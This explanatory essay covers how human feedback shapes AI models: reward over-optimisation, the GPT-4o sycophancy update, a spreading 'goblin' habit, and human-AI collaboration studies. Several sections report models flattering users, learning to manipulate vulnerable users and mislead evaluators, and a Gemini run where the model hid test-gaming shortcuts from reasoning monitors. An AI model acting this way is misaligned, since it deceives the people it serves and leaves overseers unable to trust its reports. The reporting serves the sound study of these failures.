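The annotators' judgements went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 predicted their choices with 72.5% accuracy on the September batch, but with only 56% to 58% on batches from the next three months, when guessing would give 50%. On annotators' live conversations with the characters, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%. Training on each new batch restored accuracy without making the model worse on the old ones. Meta needed new human judgements every round to keep the reward meaningful,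 so the loop wasn't becoming less dependent on people.

Fresh conversations were also better training material. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with its latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. The first copy had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth. This is evidence from a real product for the idea behind DAgger, that a model learns most from the situations it currently gets into.

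A more engaging model isn't necessarily more capable. By version 7, the model scored 50.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from, and its score on one coding test had fallen from 86.0% to 66.6%. Over roughly the same period, it got much better at staying in character, and violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Meta may be happy with that tradeoff for a social chatbot, but a developer who wanted general improvement would consider it drift.

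A new conversational style may also hold people's attention for a week and then become annoying, which a seven-day test against the previous version wouldn't reveal. Total engagement grew over the nine months, but Meta acknowledges that the model updates weren't the only cause.

In simple games, models have improved through a loop in which each round clearly feeds the next. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had small models play grid puzzles without knowing the rules. After a set of games, each model wrote down what it had learned, trained to play as if it had those notes in front of it, then played again. In a box-pushing game, the first round raised the success rate from 7.5% to 21.4%, while training on the raw game logs instead raised it only to 7.8%. The models kept improving for the two or three rounds the researchers ran. But the feedback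 came from the game, which reported things like hitting a wall, and no person corrected the models.

Two or three rounds are too few to distinguish steady gains from shrinking ones. Suppose that one product improves by 2% in every round, while another starts at 2% but gains a tenth less each time:

| Rounds | Total gain if every round adds 2% | Total gain if each round adds a tenth less |
|---|---|---|
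| 3 | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 21.9% | 13.8% |
| 20 | 48.6% | 19.1% |

After three rounds the two differ by about half a percentage point, much less than the margin of error in the Copilot trial described earlier, but after twenty rounds the difference is obvious. Cursor completes twenty rounds in a few days, so it could probably answer the question for its own products by continuing to serve an early version to a small random share of users. No company has published such a comparison. The companies also measured all of these product results themselves, and they have more reason to publish a loop that worked than one that stalled.

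## How can human feedback make a model worse?

Version 12 of Meta's chatbot scored unusually well with the reward model, yet active users did less with it. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which developers train a model so hard on a stand-in for what people want that it gets worse at providing what they want. All human feedback is a stand-in. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer. People usually like good answers, but many also like flattery, so training on thumbs-ups can make both more common.

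A little selection on a flawed reward helps, while a lot of it does harm. Suppose a model answers a question clearly 49% of the time, vaguely 49% of the time, and with a flattering falsehood 2% of the time. A careful expert would rate these answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% charm, and the charm scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 1, so the rewards come to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. (The numbers come from an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which doesn't say what the answers are.)

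On typical output this reward looks reliable, because clear answers score higher than vague ones and the falsehood rarely turns up. But if the model writes several answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, the results are:

| Answers to choose from | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

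With 20 answers to choose from, quality is already slightly worse than with no selection at all, and the reward is still rising.

### How hard can developers push?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher. Then they optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked how its true score changed.

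They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, as in the table above, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The gain in true score, R, followed a different formula for each:

- Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the distance between the optimised model and the original, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. α sets how quickly the true score rises at first as d increases, and β sets how quickly that rise slows. In the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The whole gain would be lost when picking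 the best of about 24 million.

Best-of-n limits the damage in practice because the distance d grows very slowly with n. Reinforcement learning is not limited this way, since each step starts from the model the last step produced. Its formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a model could be optimised further against them before its answers got worse. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

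Random error in the reward can't easily explain the fall in the true score. If the reward is the true score plus normally distributed noise with the same variance, selecting for high reward still raises the true score, by half as much as the reward predicts. Gao and colleagues think the fall mostly happens because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They also warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can actively manipulate the reward, which theirs could not.

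Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier chose among many candidate answers. The true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. Selecting answers by running the code instead raised the score steadily to 0.83. Running code is a much stronger check, but it covers only what the developer thought to test, and Composer's deliberately invalid tool calls exploited such a gap.

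### Does fresh feedback solve the problem?

New human judgements about the latest outputs should help, because the reward model then learns about the answers that optimisation has started to produce. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting a total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model trained for each, raises the true score by an extra β × d × log k. Going from one round to two adds about 0.69βd, and each further gain of that size requires doubling the number of rounds again. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

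In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of feedback and training on small models, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge in place of people. In each round, the judge compared pairs of answers from the latest model, and the researchers trained a new reward model on those comparisons and optimised against it. After the first round, a model that had moved far enough from the original scored below zero on the true measure. By the fourth, true scores stayed positive even at that distance. But most methods gained little after the third round, and no method eliminated over-optimisation.

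The best results came from keeping the comparisons from every round, so that information about the judge's preferences accumulated, and restarting from the original model each time. Runs that continued from the latest model often couldn't recover once they had over-optimised.

The number of comparisons also limits how much improvement is possible. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived this rough rule:

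gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

Suppose a developer collects M comparisons and lets the model move a KL divergence of K from where it started. If K is much smaller than log M, the developer wastes information in the comparisons. If K is much larger, the model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%, and doubling to 600,000 adds less than 3%. In the second toy model, where capability is N^r, the same 500-fold increase would multiply capability by 22 even with r = 0.5. The researchers tested the rule over that range with a 70-billion-parameter judge. In the basic test, the rule's curve explained 99% of the variation in the best achievable score, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and it also implies steeply diminishing returns.

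This result is a problem for loops that depend on users choosing between answers. Its implications for corrections are less clear, because corrections can add answers the model would hardly ever have produced. The proof also assumes that someone picks the pairs of answers in advance, without knowing which answers are good. A loop that keeps collecting feedback on the model's newest outputs doesn't meet that condition, and Aouad and colleagues leave this case for future work.

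### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users is an example of a flawed reward gaining influence. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

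Testing changes separately can miss the harm they do together. Suppose an honest answer gets a primary reward of 0.8 and an average user rating of 0.5, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.8. The honest answer scores higher overall as long as user ratings make up less than 40% of the total. Three changes that each shift 15% of the weight towards what users like would all pass if tested separately, but together they shift 45%, and the flattering answer then scores higher.

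The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of their pre-launch tests measured it. The trial with users relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to get good ratings in training would also do well in the trial.

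Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the good numbers and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future launches over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In it, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target, but it takes longer to measure, and people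 can be satisfied for a long time with advice that is bad for them.

### Can models learn to persuade their raters?

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and Carroll (2024) showed in simulation that training on user feedback could lead to much worse behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

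Flattery aimed only at vulnerable users is much harder to detect than flattery of everyone. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Average scores would hardly change either. If the GPT-4o update had flattered only people who were unusually open to flattery, OpenAI might well not have withdrawn it after a single weekend.

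Paid raters can be persuaded too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to convince human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also tried a reward that depended only on whether an answer was correct or a program passed all its tests. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this reward gave no credit for good explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

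A model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and vice versa. A developer who tracks only human approval may therefore undervalue the more accurate model. Corrections have the same problem, because people are unlikely to correct a wrong answer that has convinced them.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

A flawed reward can also spread a habit far beyond where the developer applied it. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. OpenAI had designed a reward to encourage Nerdy's playful style, without realising that it gave especially high scores to metaphors about creatures.

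Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. This led investigators to look at Nerdy's training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

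OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers mention goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to mention goblins.

The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but a model uses the same weights for every personality. As mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. If the rate doubled from 10% to 20% in Nerdy answers, it might double from 0.1% to 0.2% elsewhere. Even that small increase would matter, because there were 39 times as many other answers.

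OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 then used those words less often, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Investigators also found similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions, which made the habit less visible but did not remove it from the model.

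Removing a bad reward doesn't undo its effects, because the outputs it favoured may already be in the next model's training data. This complicates the advice to keep all old data. Wolf's team benefited from keeping every comparison because the same reliable judge had made them all, whereas OpenAI had kept answers that a faulty reward had helped to shape. If developers don't record where each example came from, they won't know what to remove when they discover that a reward was wrong.

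### Gemini's unspoken shortcuts

The fault in the goblin case was visible in the output, but feedback can also teach a model to hide a fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run in which this reasoning affected the model's reward.

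Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a test, and it copies the expected answer into the code. If it first writes "I'll hard-code the answer" and the grader sees this, it may get a lower reward. If it hard-codes the answer without saying so, it may avoid that penalty. Training can therefore lead the model to keep taking the shortcut but stop mentioning it.

In Google's run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

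If the run began with 100 shortcuts, the model didn't mention about 11 of them in its reasoning. If the 26% increase reflects real shortcuts, the run ended with 126, of which about 46 were unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while anyone searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

In a comparable run where Google hid the model's thoughts, the amount of talk about cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about cheating in the other run, though two runs aren't much evidence. Google says the run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

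### People found and repaired these faults

Defenders of human feedback can reply that people noticed each of these problems and fixed it. A loop doesn't need perfect feedback if people can also correct the feedback. How quickly they did so varied a lot:

| Case | What revealed it | How long it took | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | User feedback and monitoring after release | About three days from the start of the release | Return to the previous version |
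| Goblins | User complaints, staff reports, word counts | About four months from the first clear sign to the cause | Remove the reward and filter the data |
| Gemini's silent shortcuts | Checking solutions separately from reasoning | Later analysis of an existing run | Remove the visibility of the model's thoughts |

GPT-4o changed suddenly, so users could compare it with the version they had used a few days earlier. Mentions of goblins increased over several releases, and a single one in an answer seemed harmless or even charming, but they were easy to count once investigators suspected the word. Google could detect the silent shortcuts only because it could recognise cheating without relying on the model's own account.

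Visibility appears to have mattered more than severity. This is awkward for developers who release updates every few hours, because each update may change so little that users never notice the drift.

The reply is also weaker than it looks because a list of documented faults includes only those that someone found. Suppose that every update introduces ten faults, and people find and repair nine. After twenty updates they will have repaired 180 faults and the company's record will look excellent, but the model will have up to 20 faults that nobody knows about. Some may disappear by chance in later training, but any fault that raises the reward is likely to persist or grow.

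Developers seem to be getting better at this. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Given the Gemini result, the most convincing evidence for such a claim would come from checking what models did rather than what they wrote about it.

Researchers are also trying to identify harmful training pressures more systematically. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which pressures make a given trait more common during reinforcement learning. In the goblin case, a measurement like this could have pointed to the Nerdy reward months earlier, but only if someone had thought to measure mentions of goblins.

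## What do people add when they work with AI over many rounds?

Human contributions can also build up without any retraining. For example, a programmer asks for a change, looks at the result and asks for another. The same model answers every request, so any improvement has to come from the work done in those rounds. In the experiments so far, people helped most when they told the AI what was wrong or missing. They helped less when the model's answers were already better than their own, and may even have made its work worse.

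### Fifteen rounds of drawing in code

The most detailed evidence comes from *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), which reports 20 experiments with 737 participants. Vibe coding means describing what you want in ordinary language and letting AI write the code. In each chain of rounds, the goal was to recreate one of ten animal pictures in SVG, a language that describes images in code. Each round, a selector chose between the current version and the previous one. An instructor then compared the chosen version with the target and wrote down what to change, and GPT-5 rewrote the code. Other people later rated how closely each picture resembled its target.

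In the main comparison, people filled both roles in one set of 30 chains and GPT-5 filled both in another. The pictures from the two sets were about equally good after the first round. Over 15 rounds, the human-led pictures improved by up to 23%, while the AI-led ones got worse. The correlation between round number and rating was modest, at 0.25 for people and −0.23 for GPT-5, so round number accounted for only about 6% of the variation in ratings. But by the last round, the gap between the two sets was about one and a half standard deviations. People who worked through all 15 rounds alone did about as well as groups, so the advantage didn't depend on combining many people's ideas.

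The team then changed who did which job. These are the average ratings for the last three rounds:

| Who gives instructions | Who selects | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-5 | 2.9 |
| People | People | 2.7 |
| People | Nobody | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | People | 2.3 |
| People in 75% of rounds | People in 75% of rounds | 2.2 |
| People in 50% of rounds | People in 50% of rounds | 2.0 |
| People in 25% of rounds | People in 25% of rounds | 1.9 |
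| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | Nobody | 1.7 |

Letting GPT-5 select made no statistically significant difference (2.9 versus 2.7), but letting it instruct made the results much worse. The chains that mixed people and AI at random ended with higher scores than the AI-only chains, although the advantage was uncertain when people did only a quarter of the work. None of the mixed chains improved over the rounds. When GPT-5 did a quarter of the rounds, almost half of the human advantage disappeared, so an AI round seems to have done more damage than one human round could repair.

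### Why did the instructions matter so much?

People wrote about 18 words per instruction and GPT-5 wrote about 755. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't stop the decline, so length wasn't the problem. People mostly said what to change, using words like "make", "body" and "head" for every animal, while GPT-5 described the target in detail, down to the fur and the lighting. Such a description gives the code generator little information about what is wrong with the current version.

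GPT-5 also failed to detect that its pictures were worse. When Hu and colleagues used it as a rater, it scored the human-led and AI-led pictures about equally overall, and scored the AI-led ones higher in the early rounds. Quality fell in the AI-led chains, which could not happen if the selector always kept the better of two pictures, so GPT-5 must sometimes have kept the one that people thought was worse.

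Yet adding GPT-5 as selector raised the final rating from 2.3 to 2.9 when people wrote the instructions, but made no difference when GPT-5 wrote them. GPT-5 was also stricter than people in judging changes that people had asked for, accepting 38% of them compared with 66%. This may be because a model tends to miss the same faults when it judges a picture as when it decides what to change, which would make it more useful for checking someone else's ideas.

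### Would a stronger model do better?

The decline in ratings didn't occur in every setup. In the main experiment, GPT-5 read the code for the current version, while people saw the picture. When GPT-5 saw only the picture, ratings stayed flat, and the final gap to the human-led chains shrank from about 1.0 to 0.6. But when it got both the code and the picture, ratings fell faster than in the main experiment, so the difference in what GPT-5 and people saw doesn't fully explain the decline.

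The team also tried Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as instructor and selector, with GPT-5 still writing the code. Ratings stayed flat with both, though Claude's final pictures scored 2.25, well above GPT-5's 1.7. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may well have closed more of the gap. There is stronger evidence that none of these models improved the pictures over the rounds without human help.

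This probably depends on the task too. Human raters decided what counted as a good likeness, so human instructors had an advantage. In the grid puzzles described earlier, models improved over several rounds with no human help, because the game itself reported failed moves. More rounds with people don't always help. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026), where people advise a group of AI agents, accuracy rose substantially from one round to four, then fell with a fifth.

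### Better models, same final grade

People don't always improve AI output, even in a single session. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or with none. Participants did tasks from their own profession, such as analysing an A/B test or evaluating a vendor's contract. Each task took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, plus another $15 if an expert graded the result at least 5 out of 7.

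For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, experts also graded the answers that 11 of the models gave to the same prompts without human help. People working alone averaged 3.5, and people with any AI model averaged 4.3. The weakest models scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, so people were adding something to their output. The strongest models scored between 5 and 6 alone, but the people who used them averaged only about 4.3.

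Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the models' own grades by 0.51 points. It changed the grades of people using them by −0.03, with a margin of error of about ±0.3. The trial can't rule out that people did slightly better with stronger models, but they clearly gained less than the models did.

The trial doesn't show that participants ever saw the good output that Merali describes them as degrading. They used the models through a chat window and could ask for help with one paragraph or ignore the model. On average, they rated how much they used it at 3.6 out of 5. With a strong model, someone who pasted in the whole task and submitted the answer unchanged would often have earned the bonus, so it is surprising that more people didn't do this. They may have trusted their own drafts more, or they may never have asked for a complete answer. In a summary of the trial, *Scaling Laws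 for Economic Impacts*, Merali says that the mechanism is unknown and that the experiment wasn't designed to identify it.

The trial's main result was that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. This is also weaker evidence about stronger models than it seems, because the calculation counts people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022. Part of the trend could therefore come from having any AI at all. Among people who had AI, more compute was associated with faster work, but the association wasn't statistically significant.

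Translators did benefit from stronger models. Merali (2024), in an earlier paper with the same title, gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in model compute raised the grades of their translations by 0.18 standard deviations and their speed by 12.3%. The flat grades in the later trial therefore don't generalize to all work with AI. The difference might be that translators can compare each sentence with the original, which would make it easier to see when the model's version is good enough to keep.

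### How better AI can produce less

A person may also check too little. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of a worker who has C hours to divide between projects. Each project takes t₀ hours to set up. The AI then attempts it, and the worker spends t hours checking and repairing the result. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the logarithm of its scale and α measures how much scale helps with this kind of task. If the AI fails, the worker repairs the result with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successful projects is:

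(1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀)

More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The best amount of checking, t, satisfies t + t₀ + 1 = e^(αs + t), so the worker should check less as the AI improves. Once αs reaches ln(1 + t₀), the worker should stop checking and start new projects.

If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI always leads to at least as many successes. The trouble comes when the worker gets α wrong. Suppose the worker has 100 hours and each project takes an hour to set up. The table shows the number of successful projects for a worker who knows the true α, one who thinks it is 2.5 times as high, and one who thinks the AI is useless:

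| AI's success rate alone | Accurate view | Overrates the AI | Thinks the AI is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 33.4 | 32.8 | 33.3 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 30.3 | 34.7 |
| 25% | 36.9 | 25.0 | 35.5 |
| 40% | 42.8 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 39.2 |

When the AI succeeds 20% of the time, the overconfident worker believes it succeeds 43% of the time and checks each project for 15 minutes instead of 49. At 25%, the worker believes the figure is 51% and stops checking. The worker then starts 100 projects and completes 25, fewer than without AI. The distrustful worker never loses from a better AI but misses much of the gain. Qi and Wang proved that both patterns hold in general, although output falls only if the worker overrates the AI by enough.

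They also expect such misjudgements to last. An AI's performance varies a lot between tasks, new models arrive before people have learned the limits of the old ones, and someone who ignores the AI's advice often never finds out whether it was right.

In this model, the only consequence of a failed project is the lost reward. If failures did more harm, as when a bug leaks customers' data, more checking would be worthwhile. The model also assumes that checking never spoils a correct answer, so it can't explain why people in the Yale trial scored below what a strong AI model could do alone. Other researchers have found similar paradoxes with different causes. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) show that more AI assistance can lower productivity because of how people develop their skills or because the AI is unreliable. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work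 by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that checkers become harder and more expensive to motivate as AI becomes more reliable.

### Feedback that AI judges miss

If models overlook their own faults, a person who points one out should be adding information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* tested this by planting the faults. The researchers took strong answers to 500 hard questions and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each one in four ways. In one example, a command that deleted inactive users from a database lost its condition, so it would delete every user. Gemini 3 Flash and a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the damaged answers, with different amounts of simulated feedback from a user. The table shows how often they fixed the fault:

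| Model | No feedback | Told that something is wrong | Told what is wrong | Told how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

Being told only that its answer was wrong helped the weaker model noticeably. The stronger model needed the feedback less because it found most of the faults itself. This fits the earlier objection that better models leave people less to correct, but the faults were small and artificial. On 1,000 real user complaints, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

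A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the versions made with and without feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash's repairs of planted faults, it preferred the version without feedback 38% of the time and the one with feedback 27% of the time, and the rest were ties. These choices may have been right, since both versions often fixed the fault and the one without feedback may have been better in other ways. When the feedback was needed for the fix, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fixed version 55% of the time for planted faults and 34% of the time for real complaints. It did better on Qwen's answers, at 81% and 54%, probably because faults that were too hard for Qwen were still easy for it to judge.

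Gemini 3 Flash's results as a judge are further evidence of shared blind spots. It chose the right answer 88% of the time when it could fix the fault unaided, but 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. The judges also seemed to favour changes in style over substance. A developer who uses AI judges to decide which feedback to keep could therefore discard the feedback that taught the model most.

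The results for planted faults are more reliable than those for real complaints. A model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed closely with a human annotator's on planted faults (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but only weakly on real conversations (0.24). The study also obtained no reliable human verdict on which version was better overall, because people found such long, technical answers too difficult to compare.

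### What professional writers changed

Skilled people can improve AI text a great deal when readers care about taste as well as accuracy. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction. The paragraphs came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all now old models. The resulting LAMP corpus contains 8,035 edits.

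About three quarters of the edits replaced one phrase with another. The most common reasons were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and clichés (17%). Among edits that didn't simply delete text, about 70% kept the meaning, while others added something new. For instance, in a paragraph about a father and daughter at a restaurant, the writer added that they had been going there for two years, since the mother died.

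Twelve of the writers then ranked three versions of the same paragraph without knowing where each came from, and nobody judged a paragraph they had edited. On average, the human-edited version ranked 1.5, the AI-edited version 2.0, and the original 2.5. The AI's edits imitated examples from the human writers, so the ranking doesn't show how well a model can improve its text on its own.

In half of these comparisons, the writers had already marked the passages that needed work, but the AI's edits had the same average rank as when it found the passages itself. The difficulty was in rewriting them. Models were good at simplifying ornate sentences but bad at adding detail. When asked to make a description of a man more specific, one model gave him a face like "a topographic map of the city's corruption and neglect".

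In the drawing experiment, by contrast, GPT-5 could make the changes but had trouble identifying which ones were needed. So what people can usefully add depends on which part of the job the model does badly, and also on the person. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made about 6 each, and they often disagreed about what was wrong. The judges were all writers too, so the rankings may not reflect what other readers would like.

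*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) later used the edits to train a model that edits paragraphs and reward models for writing quality. A reward model then picks the best of several edited versions. This could bring some of the writers' taste to text they never see, though a corrected paragraph can still contain mistakes from the original draft.

### When does a person add information?

People can improve AI output even if they are worse at the job than the AI, provided that they make different mistakes and don't change too much. Suppose a person and a model each estimate the cost of a building project. Neither is biased, their errors are independent, and the person's average squared error is always 4. The person submits the midpoint between the two estimates. As the model improves, the squared error changes like this:

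| Model alone | Midpoint | Best possible mix | Person's share in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.44 | 11% |

At first the midpoint is better than either estimate. Once the model's squared error falls below a third of the person's, the midpoint is worse than the model alone. The error of the midpoint never falls below 1, even as the model improves. This pattern looks a lot like the Yale trial, where people improved the work of weak models, and the grades of people using strong models stayed flat. In the last row, the person's estimate still contains useful information, but it should get only 11% of the weight.

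Combining a person and a model gains nothing if both make the same mistakes, which is more likely when they work from the same material. The writing and analysis tasks in the Yale trial were self-contained, so a strong model could see everything the professional could. In other cases, the person had something to contribute that even a better model might lack. The programmer in the online shop knew the shipping rule and the model didn't. Users who complained about an answer knew what they had wanted, and people looking at a drawing of a cat could see what was wrong with it as a human rater would.

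How people contribute also matters. Someone who says "the ears are too small" changes one thing in a picture and leaves the rest to the model, while someone who rewrites a report may replace many good sentences to fix a few bad ones. People working with strong models should therefore probably supply facts, goals and complaints, then let the model do most of the rewriting. For the creative writing in the LAMP corpus, however, the models' rewriting was the weak part, and skilled writers did better by changing the text themselves.

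The AI can also pull work towards the average. Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to human-only or human–AI teams, which produced 11,024 advertisements for a think tank. Human–AI teams made 50% more ads per worker, with better text but worse images, and their ads were more alike. If each team starts from a similar draft and makes a few sensible changes, every ad may improve while the collection loses variety. Grading each ad separately wouldn't reveal that loss of variety, but it would matter if later teams built on those ads or a developer trained a model on them.

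Keeping the earlier version is an easy way to protect against bad changes. In the human-led drawing chains, removing the option to go back lowered the final rating from 2.7 to 2.3. The Yale trial could have included a similar step, comparing the participant's report with the model's own answer and submitting the better one. That would have required a judge who could tell which was better, and an AI judge might have rejected exactly those human changes that fixed problems the model couldn't detect.

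## How do AI errors get into the corrections themselves?

Human contributions add new information to the loop only if they contain something other than the model's own mistakes. Developers usually count a correction as human because a person submitted it, but that person may have fixed only part of the error, copied the answer from a chatbot, or gradually come to share the model's bias. People also publish machine-written text, which developers may collect along with human writing.

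### Corrections that go only part of the way

Suppose an employee of the online shop wrongly tells its assistant that foreign orders take 10 days to arrive, when they take 4. A colleague thinks the new estimate is high and changes it to 8.2 days. She has moved it only 30% of the way to the truth, so her correction still contains 70% of the first employee's error. If the shop later deletes everything the first employee entered and retrains the assistant, the 8.2 stays in the data under her name.

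In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) measured this effect in simulated robots. One robot had to carry an object through a high or a low gap in a wall and put it down on the other side. Three "users", which were programs with fixed preferences, took turns correcting the robot, and it retrained after each turn. In some runs the users took over the controls completely. In others they only nudged the robot, and the recorded correction was

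a = (1 − α) × a_robot + α × a_user

Here a_robot is what the robot would have done, a_user is what the user wanted, and α is the strength of the correction. At α = 0.3, 70% of the recorded action comes from the robot, as in the delivery estimate.

Because the users were programs, the researchers could rerun the whole history without one of them. They compared the resulting robot with one retrained by deleting that user's data afterwards and repeating the other training sessions in order. When users took over the controls, the two robots differed only as much as the randomness of training would produce. With nudges at α = 0.3, the difference was 1.5 times that large. The retrained robot also kept slightly too many of the deleted user's habits, because the other users' corrections contained them.

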